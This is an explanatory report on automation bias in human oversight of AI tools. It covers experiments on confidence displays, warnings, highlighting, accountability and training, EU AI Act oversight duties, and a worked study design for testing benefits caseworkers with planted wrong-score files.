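Even calibrated confidence scores help only if reviewers are more accurate than the AI on some cases. Suppose a system is 95% confident about 80 claims and 60% confident about another 20. If caseworkers always follow it, they get 88 decisions right (76 + 12). If they would get 80% of the 20 uncertain claims right working alone, deciding those themselves raises the total to 92. But if those claims are hard for everyone and caseworkers would get only 55% right, doing so lowers the total to 87.

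In the first experiment of *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people guessed from census records whether someone earned over $50,000. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but this better-calibrated trust did not improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. Their participants had little such knowledge. Some saw the person's marital status, which their version of the model lacked, but leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

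*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with a better result. The team, which also ran the Lahore trial with planted errors, gave 72 physicians trained to use AI six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it seriously wrong. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage and traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

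The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to the chatbot's own confidence. Other models may be good at spotting an error that researchers have inserted, but if they all share a misconception, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning.

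Language models can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such phrases need calibrating as much as percentages do, because readers learn to skip a hedge that appears on every answer and reject good advice when a model hedges reliable answers.

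### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A warning is cheap and aims to change what people expect before they start. Vicente and Matute tested one in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always samples with the same mix of cells. They then classified 25 more without it. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI had been wrong:

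| Experiment | Warning | With the AI: warned / not warned | After its removal: warned / not warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% / 29% | 7% / 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% / 30% | 14% / 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% / 35% | 15% / 24% |

In the third experiment, people who never had the AI's help misclassified 4% of these samples in the first phase and 6% in the second. The unwarned group's 24% was significantly higher than that 6%, so the AI's bias persisted after the AI was removed.

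It is less certain whether a warning prevents this. The same general message worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. After the AI was removed, the warned group's 15% was not significantly different from either the 6% for people who never had the AI or the unwarned group's 24%, though Vicente and Matute take the first comparison as a sign that the warning helped. In the first experiment, a third group was told that 80% of recommendations were correct. Its error rate with the AI was 20%, between those of the other two groups, and results for the two wordings did not differ significantly, so the advice to state error rates instead of accuracy rates goes a little beyond the evidence.

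The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. Like the users of the flight-simulation aid in 1999, they knew roughly how often the system failed but still followed it.

None of the experiments tests the trade-off properly. The task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI completely would have scored almost full marks, so there was little penalty for distrusting it. The sessions in the second and third experiments also lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people stop reading a message, as a caseworker might after seeing it every morning for a year.

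### Colours and percentages

The look of a score can influence people even when the evidence stays the same. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark one student paper, which the researchers had written to be of medium quality. With it came a report from a fictitious AI-text detector, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. In half of the reports, four ordinary sentences appeared in red. The average marks out of 100 were:

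| | No highlighting | Red highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% AI content | 73 | 72 |
| 87% AI content | 61 | 52 |

A teacher who believes that a chatbot wrote an essay may reasonably give it less credit for originality. The lower ratings for logical structure are harder to justify; they fell from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7 when teachers saw the higher percentage without the highlighting. Highlighting sentences in red added no evidence, but teachers took another nine marks off a paper they already suspected. If the pass mark were 60, the highlighting would have turned the average mark from a pass into a fail.

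Du and colleagues used a single paper and two extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had used a detector before. The reports with red sentences also had different wording, so the colour may not explain all of the difference. Still, the differences are large, and a red banner on a fraud score could plausibly likewise make an insurer's letter look suspicious when it would otherwise look genuine.

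Colour seems to have helped the physicians in Lahore, where it reflected how reliable each piece of advice was. An office can check whether the colour of its own banner does the same by testing the banner on closed files, as it would test an explanation.

### Accountability and training

Accountability gives people a reason to check, because they expect to have to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier study of professional pilots, manipulating accountability had no significant effect. Pilots may respond less than students to the prospect of an interview about their performance because they already answer for their decisions every day.

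What people are accountable for affects how carefully they check AI outputs. An office that judges its staff by how many claims they close holds them accountable for speed, which gives them a reason to check less.

Training has a weaker record. In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, planted errors still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Their traffic light later improved the scores of physicians who had also had AI training, so changes to the screen can help even after training.

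Letting trainees see the AI fail may work better than telling them that it can. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI make mistakes early on were less inclined to follow it later, but they warn that a bad first impression can put people off a good system. Training should mix the system's typical errors with correct outputs that look odd, because seeing only failures would teach caseworkers to distrust everything. It should also tell trainees after each output whether they were right to accept it.

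The same principle applies to accountability. If supervisors review only overrides, caseworkers can avoid scrutiny by following the score, as some hotline workers did in Allegheny. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions makes caseworkers as likely to face scrutiny for accepting a wrong score as for rejecting a correct one.

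## Designing a study for one organisation

An organisation that wants to study its own reviewers should first find out what the law requires of them. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

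A benefits office's fraud score would count as high-risk. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's list of worked examples, includes a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even though a case handler then decides which are fraudulent. The Commission may still update its examples.

The duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will now apply to tools like the fraud score from 2 December 2027. Public authorities whose tools are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for what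 "aware" means in practice.

### Awareness and the division of duties

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14 for requiring only awareness of automation bias. They fear that providers will just add a notice about it to the instructions. They argue that this shouldn't be enough, because the article also requires effective oversight, so someone has to check whether the notice works. The experiments support their concern, since students who estimated an AI's error rate fairly accurately still followed many of its errors.

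The Act also places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the wrong party. Article 14 gives it to the provider, which controls the tool's screen and instructions. But the bias occurs in the office that uses the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, and which controls caseloads, training and deadlines. In Allegheny County, for example, monthly meetings about override rates put pressure on staff to follow the score, and no change to the software would have removed that pressure. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a duty concerning automation bias could plausibly be read into it.

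Either duty would be hard to enforce. A single decision rarely proves automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including how quickly reviewers decided. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios.

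Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", though they doubt legislators would require anything so expensive.

Data protection law is another reason for an office to run such a test. It restricts fully automated decisions about people, and in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when a person formally makes it and the office has met its duties under the AI Act. If caseworkers nearly always follow the fraud score, their decisions would be at risk of counting as automated.

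### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several over-optimistic assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An office can turn each one into something to check:

| Assumption | The EDPS's example | What a benefits office could check |
|---|---|---|
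| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | Whether scores are less accurate for unusual claims, such as those from self-employed people |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions | Whether a file with missing records still gets an ordinary score |
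| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment | How often caseworkers follow wrong scores |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score | How often the score changes a decision |
| Human operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm | Whether caseworkers can override a score without permission |
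| People and machines work better together | Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed after an automated system pushed their noses down | Whether caseworkers with the score do better than the score alone |

The examples vary in strength. The Durham officers' decisions often matched the score, but the Dane County trial showed that a high match rate doesn't prove deference. The EDPS attributes the Boeing crashes partly to over-reliance, although it also reports that the pilots distrusted the system. The assumption about authority is the most useful one for an office to examine, because the office can check it by reading its own procedures before collecting any data.

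### Can oversight rules do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adopting the tool.

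One reply is that Green's first claim is too general. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they had information that the tool lacked. Another is that oversight can involve more than one person checking one output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe further layers, such as developers who watch for falling accuracy across many cases and compliance officers who can demand changes. They define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who never prevents harm wouldn't count as effective oversight. But they share Green's worry that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

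These replies show that oversight can work, but not that it works in any particular office, so Green's demand for evidence still stands. An agency that tests its reviewers only after adopting a tool produces that evidence late, and a good result could help to legitimise a bad tool. If caseworkers catch most wrong scores, that doesn't establish that the office should score claimants for fraud.

### Matching the method to the setting

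The right method depends on what the office wants to know and on its circumstances:

| Setting | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Few users | How do they check outputs, and what stops them from overriding? | Observation and interviews, then closed files that each person judges with and without the output |
| Rare faults | Would anyone notice a fault? | Test faults, spread over many reviewers and a long period |
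| No ground truth | Does the tool steer people's choices? | Copies of files in which chance decides which defensible option the tool favours |
| Tool not yet deployed | Would people do better with the tool than without it? | An experiment on closed files that also scores the tool alone |
| Tool already in use | How many wrong outputs get through, and would a change help? | Fieldwork, then test files and a staggered change |

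An office may fit more than one row. If it has six reviewers and faults are rare, it can't measure its miss rate precisely in any reasonable time, and it will learn more from watching how its reviewers work.

### An example with 60 caseworkers

Suppose a benefits agency has 60 caseworkers in five teams of 12. They handle 3,000 files a week, and an AI tool that has been in use for two years gives each file a fraud score. The agency wants to know how often caseworkers follow a wrong score and whether a new screen would help.

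Fieldwork comes first, because the agency doesn't yet know how its caseworkers check files. A university researcher spends three weeks with the teams, taking notes as described earlier, and learns three things that affect the design. Caseworkers read high-scored files fairly closely but only click through the documents in low-scored ones, like R. in the earlier field note. One team leader goes through the scores every morning and removes any that look silly, so test files have to enter the queue after that point. Caseworkers also remember claimants' names, so the test files should come from another district.

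A study that began with the test files could have gone wrong on all three points. It might have counted opened documents as checks, and it would have credited one team with catching errors that its leader had caught.

The fieldwork also suggests testing a new screen that hides the score until the caseworker has typed in the pay shown on the payslips and the pay that reached the claimant's bank account. This form of cognitive forcing is aimed at the comparison that caseworkers were skipping.

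Real faults are too rare to rely on, so for the next ten weeks, 1% of files are test files with scores that the agency knows to be wrong. They are altered copies of closed files on which the tool made a mistake, so they reflect errors it really makes. Half are honest claims with a high score, and half contain forged payslips but have a low score. The agency adds an equal number of test files with correct scores, so that anyone who recognises a test file can't assume its score is wrong.

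The tool's known mistakes are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has found, because somebody has already noticed them. People may well miss a larger share of errors in real work than in a study that uses them.

The teams switch to the new screen one at a time, in random order, after weeks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If they all switched in week 6, the agency couldn't tell the screen's effect from that of an end-of-quarter rush. If managers chose the order, they might start with their keenest team.

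### How precise the results would be

The 30 wrong-score test files a week add up to 300 over the ten weeks, or five per caseworker. With a within-person correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier sample-size calculation:

Design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 1.8 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.08

The agency can therefore estimate its overall miss rate to within about 8 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This treats the 60 caseworkers as a sample of the people who might do the job, which makes sense if staff come and go. For the current 60 alone, the margin is about 5 points.

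Five files are too few to estimate an individual's miss rate. If a caseworker misses two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Even if all 60 caseworkers had the same 40% chance of missing each test file, about five of them would miss at least four files by chance, and another five or so would miss none.

The comparison between the screens is also much less precise than the overall rate. Each screen gets 150 of the wrong-score test files, but the analysis has to allow for differences between teams and changes from week to week, so the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. The new screen would have to cut the miss rate by around 25 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Halving the margin would take about four times as many test files.

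### Reading the numbers with the field notes

Here is one possible set of results:

| Caseworker followed a wrong score | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, forged payslips | 54 of 75 (72%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| High score, honest claim | 24 of 75 (32%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| All | 78 of 150 (52%) | 42 of 150 (28%) |

The overall miss rate is 40%. The agency also asked caseworkers in another office to judge the same files without any score, and they got about 20% of each kind wrong. So on the old screen, the low scores raised the error rate far more than the high ones did.

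The field notes suggest that caseworkers read high-scored files because opening an investigation means writing a justification, whereas they could approve a low-scored file after clicking through it. The new screen made them compare the payslips with the bank statement, and nearly all of the improvement was in the files where that comparison would expose the fraud. A manager who had only the numbers might conclude instead that caseworkers trust low scores more, and start a campaign to make them more sceptical.

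The notes can also explain exceptions. Suppose the third team to switch missed 15 of its 30 test files on the new screen, while the other four teams missed 27 of 120. The team might have been unlucky, or the screen might not suit everyone. But the researcher sat with this team in week 8 and saw the caseworkers type the payslip figure into both boxes, because they had a backlog and their team leader had told them to save time that way. This gives the agency a reason to deal with the backlog before it blames the screen. The researcher should also check the other teams for the same shortcut, since it is easy to find an explanation that fits one bad result afterwards.

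### From results to a decision

Before the first test file goes out, the agency should decide what it will do in response to each possible result. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the new screen may find a reason to keep it whatever the results are.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Far fewer misses and few extra rejections of right scores | Adopt the new screen |
| Far fewer misses, but perhaps many extra rejections | Adopt it, with a second reviewer for each override of a low score |
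| No clear difference | Keep the old screen, then extend the study or test another change |
| Many misses on both screens | Stop treating caseworkers' review as a safeguard, and suspend the score if its errors do serious harm |
| No more misses than without a score | Improve the evidence or the training, because the score isn't the cause |

To choose between the first two rows, the agency needs to know how many more correct scores caseworkers reject on the new screen than on the old one. Too few test files have correct scores to show a small change, but the ordinary logs cover about 3,000 files a week. If overrides rise from 7% of ordinary files on the old screen to 9% on the new one, after adjusting for differences between weeks, that is 60 more overrides a week.

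The agency then needs the tool's error rate. Investigators decide 300 randomly chosen ordinary files again without seeing the score, and find that the score was wrong in 15, or 5%. That implies about 150 wrong scores a week. If caseworkers catch an extra 24% of those, as they did with the test files, they catch 36 more a week. In the other 24 new overrides, caseworkers reject a correct score, and most of these overrides will lead to an investigation of an honest claimant.

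The margin of 18 points makes this much less certain, because the true improvement could be as small as 6 points. In that case, the 60 extra overrides would include only 9 catches and 51 mistakes. The result therefore belongs in the second row. A second reviewer would protect most of the honest claimants, and the second reviewer's decisions would gradually show how many of the new overrides are right.

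The calculation also assumes that the tool's real errors resemble those in the test files. If most real errors are high scores for honest claimants, the new screen will do much less good.

### Protecting claimants and staff

No real claimant should get a wrong score for the study. Test files need changed names and reference numbers that the payment system will reject. The software should withdraw each file as soon as the caseworker records a decision, before a letter goes out. Caseworkers sometimes phone an employer or an insurer to check a document, so the phone numbers in a test file should reach the research team.

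The study can also harm claimants by delaying their claims. At ten minutes each, the 600 test files would take 100 hours of staff time, and the agency should pay for cover to prevent delays. If the investigators who re-decide ordinary files find that a claimant wrongly lost money, the agency has to correct the decision immediately, even if that reveals part of the study to the caseworker involved.

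Staff should know in advance that some files in the coming months will be tests, but not which ones. The notice will probably make them a little more careful, which is another reason to suspect that the real miss rate is higher than the measured one. Because all five teams get the same notice, it shouldn't favour either screen. Each caseworker should be able to keep their results out of the analysis by telling the outside researcher, without their manager finding out. Consent is never entirely free when the employer is asking, so it helps to agree the plan with staff representatives. Article 26 already requires employers to inform these representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

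The agency should also promise in writing not to use the results in appraisals or discipline. To make the promise easy to keep, the outside researcher can hold the list that links names to results and give managers only the figures for the whole office. The promise is partly for fairness, since a manager who warned everyone with four or more misses might be warning some people for bad luck. It also protects the study, because staff who expect punishment will look for test files instead of checking claims.

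The agency also needs an agreement on publication before the study starts, including the provider's written permission if its contract restricts what the agency can disclose. The agency should publish the plan, the raw counts and the result even if the new screen makes no clear difference, because if agencies published only their successes, others would overestimate what a new screen can do. With a margin of 18 points, finding no clear difference wouldn't prove that the screen is useless, but other offices could combine the result with their own.

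### Signs that the study is failing

The most serious problem is staff recognising the test files. Each week, the researcher can ask caseworkers to name any files they thought were tests. If they name 30% of the test files but only 3% of the real ones, they can tell the two apart, perhaps because of an old form or because the same insurer's letter appears twice. The researcher can also check the logs for caseworkers who spend much longer on test files than on similar real ones. These caseworkers have probably recognised the tests, and if so, the measured miss rate will be too low.

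If misses fall steadily in teams that still have the old screen, staff may be getting used to the tests. Or they may have heard about the new screen and started comparing payslips with bank statements on their own. That would be good for claimants, but it would make the new screen look less useful than it is. A researcher who visits those teams can usually find out which explanation is right.

Decisions by managers or the provider can undermine the study. A manager may postpone a team's switch because the team is busy, so the order is no longer random. The provider may update the model in week 6, after which the old error rate no longer applies. Someone may also ask for a list of the caseworkers who missed the most test files. If the agency provides the list, it should stop the study, because the staff agreed to take part on the understanding that their managers would not see such a list.
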